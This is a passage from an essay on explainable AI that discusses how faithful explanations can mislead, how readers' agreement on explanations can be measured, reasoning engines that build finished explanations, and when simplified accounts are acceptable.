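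An explanation can be true to the model and still mislead people. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested four kinds of explanation, all true to the model, on 200 people and examined what they concluded about things the explanations didn't specify. Counterfactual explanations and descriptions of the model's architecture were harder to understand than a list of feature importances or a picture of the model's decision boundaries, but they misled people less. Readers who find an explanation easy may be more willing to fill in what it leaves out.

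Testers could measure how far explanations diverge by asking readers to write why the system gave its output. Two people who don't know the readers' backgrounds would then sort the answers by the cause they name, so that "parent of a parent" and "grandparent" count as the same. These two sorters should first check how often they agree. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, two annotators agreed on 90 percent of the concepts in one set of material but only 74 percent in another, where the concepts were more subjective. Agreement on free-text explanations will probably be closer to the second figure.

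A simple score is the chance that two randomly chosen readers give the same explanation. If n readers out of N give a particular one, the score is

```
agreement = sum of n(n − 1) over all explanations / (N(N − 1))
```

Suppose the bank's system emits "two jobs", "moved recently" and "city centre" with a rejection. Of 20 applicants, 16 think the bank is worried about unstable work and four think it is worried about high rent. Of 20 loan officers, five name unstable work and 15 name high rent. The probability that two randomly chosen people agree is 0.66 for two applicants and 0.61 for two officers, but only 0.35 for an applicant and an officer. Comparing agreement within and between groups shows how much of the disagreement comes from background, the subject of Doran and colleagues' warning.

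High agreement doesn't make an explanation true, because readers may share a wrong assumption. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people who saw no explanation expected an AI system to classify images correctly in 73 percent of trials. According to the paper, this suggests that they projected their own beliefs onto the system, since they found the task easy. Readers who project the same beliefs could agree perfectly on an explanation even if the system works in a completely different way.

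The tester can find out which explanation is right by using a case where the two predict different outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about a translation model that seems either to handle gender directly or to use professions as a substitute for it. Both explanations fit the existing evidence, and only tests on unfamiliar inputs can show which is right. The bank could test an applicant with one secure job and a very high rent. If the system accepts her, that is evidence against the officers' explanation.

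### Letting the system do the reasoning

Doran and colleagues instead propose connecting a comprehensible system to a reasoning engine and a *knowledge base*, a store of facts about how the concepts behind the symbols are related. The engine would combine the symbols with these facts to produce a finished explanation. If the system emits "conveyor belt" and "forklift" for a photograph labeled "factory", the engine could explain the label using a stored fact that both are common in factories. They call such a system *truly explainable* because the user no longer has to construct the explanation.

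This makes the reader's job easier, because she doesn't need to know what factories contain, and two readers with different backgrounds receive the same argument. But they still have to understand it. Someone who doesn't know what a forklift is needs that word explained, and a long deduction may be harder to follow than the three words it replaces. Saribatur and colleagues found borderline evidence that readers do better when related details are grouped, which also suggests that the longer version may be harder.

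People also have to read the system's explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers hid an attention test inside an explanation, and 87 percent of the people who saw it failed. Many could solve the task by glancing at the data and the system's suggestion, so they may not have needed to read further. A finished explanation can therefore save work for people who want one but have no effect on people who don't.

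A more serious problem is that a valid deduction may not reflect how the system reached its answer. The engine can show that a photograph with a conveyor belt and a forklift is probably of a factory, but the vision system may have relied on the grey walls. All readers would then receive the same wrong account, so testers could no longer detect the error from disagreement among them. Doran and colleagues mention research that extracts logical rules from neural networks, which could connect the engine's reasoning to the system's own. Testers would still have to check those rules by changing the features the rules name and seeing whether the system's output changes.

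Doran and colleagues also consider it fortunate that current systems leave judgements about safety and fairness to users, because a person can then stop an unethical recommendation. A persuasive finished explanation could weaken that safeguard. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), adding uninformative material to an explanation made people less likely to notice that a model was severely biased. That material wasn't a logical deduction, so the result is only a warning about what can happen when an explanation looks complete.

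An experiment could measure how much of the burden the engine removes. One group would get only the symbols, another would get the symbols and the deduction, and both would predict the system's output for new cases. In some of these cases, the deduction should imply a different output from the one the system gives. If people in the second group agree more and answer faster but do worse on those cases, the engine has made the system easier to explain without helping people understand it better.

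### When an incomplete account is enough

A defender of simple explanations can reply that nobody needs the whole truth about a system. Doran and colleagues say that completeness might not be desirable. A doctor may build on a patient's incomplete and partly inaccurate ideas about her illness, or leave out worrying details that don't affect her treatment. If an explanation had to convey everything a specialist knows, the patient couldn't use it.

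This is a good reply to anyone who treats every omission as a failure of faithfulness, but leaving something out is different from saying something false. A patient who is told that her arteries are narrowed, and nothing about the chemistry, has a true account and knows enough to decide whether to take her tablets. If the doctor compares her arteries to blocked pipes, she may make the same decision but also wrongly conclude that someone could flush them clean. That belief does no harm unless it later leads her to refuse the tablets in the hope of a quicker cure.

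A tester can therefore judge a simplified explanation by the decisions its users have to make. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the correctness of an explanation as the share of the model's predictions that it reproduces. This is a useful start, but it gives every prediction equal weight. An explanation that reproduces 95 percent of the bank's decisions may be fine for an applicant who only wants to know whether to apply. But if the 5 percent it fails to reproduce are all rejections of people from one postcode, it is unsuitable for those people and for an auditor.

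Simplification is also safer when people can ask for more detail, as a patient can with her doctor. A system that shows applicants a short reason for a decision could keep a fuller account for anyone who wants to challenge it, provided that both explanations have passed the same check against what the system does.
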